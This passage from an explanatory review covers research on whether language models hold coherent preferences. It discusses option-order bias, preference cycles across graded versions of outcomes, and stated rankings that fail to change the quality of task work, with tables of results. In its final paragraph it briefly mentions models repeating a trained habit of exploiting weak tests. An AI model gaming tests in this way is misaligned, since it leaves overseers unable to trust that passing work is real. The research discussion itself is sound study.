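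The order of the options affected some choices. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever option was labelled A. It chose the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always choosing A indicates indifference. They therefore averaged the answers over both orders, which made the rankings fit much better. Their explanation suits this example, but the averaging also removes one kind of inconsistency before the test for consistency.

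*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), by contrast, found important inconsistencies in moral preferences by sampling several phrasings, whereas most evaluations use one.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, a model that prefers a treatment that relieves a disease to some other outcome should also prefer a cure to that outcome. If it prefers the cure to the relief but the other outcome to the cure, its preferences form a cycle.

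The researchers took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A second language model checked their order. The researchers then asked the model being tested to choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each question 20 times. A set of seven passed if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The table gives the percentage of sets that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest.

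| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict because a set fails if it has even one small dip. If each of the six steps up had an independent 10% chance of a reversal, only 53% of the sets would pass. But the test is lenient towards a model that always chooses the first option, which would score 50% for every version and pass every time.

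These results don't directly contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes picked at random are usually far apart in value and easy to rank, while neighbouring versions of one outcome are close in value. Models may rank very different outcomes consistently but similar ones unreliably.

### From stated choices to long tasks

A coherent ranking need not affect the work a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured the preferences of seven models and found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language models judged pairs of results without seeing the promises. The table shows how often the judges preferred the work produced under the first condition.

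| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort, against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better or worse work, but their own rankings made no detectable difference to its quality. Developers may have trained them to do a task well whatever its purpose, in which case their preferences could still matter when the task is to choose. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences did predict advice about donations. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which preferences inferred from a model's choices between uncertain actions predicted its later actions substantially better than the preferences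 it stated.

A model can be consistent in its stated choices and erratic over a long task, partly because researchers measure the two differently. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers to each question, which reduces variance, as averaging attempts on GPQA does. If a model chooses its preferred option 70% of the time, the majority of 21 answers will match that preference about 97% of the time. In a long task, the model usually acts only once at each step, so its variance is not averaged out in this way.

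Long tasks also give small errors more chances to matter. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If the mistakes fall in different places on each attempt, the failures will look erratic even if the model would always choose success over failure when asked. A stable preference for success helps only if the model notices its mistake and can still undo it.

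Conversely, a model's answers about its values might change with the wording of the question even though it repeats a habit learned in training, such as exploiting weak tests, across many tasks. Consistency training can make some stable faults more common, and those would count as bias.
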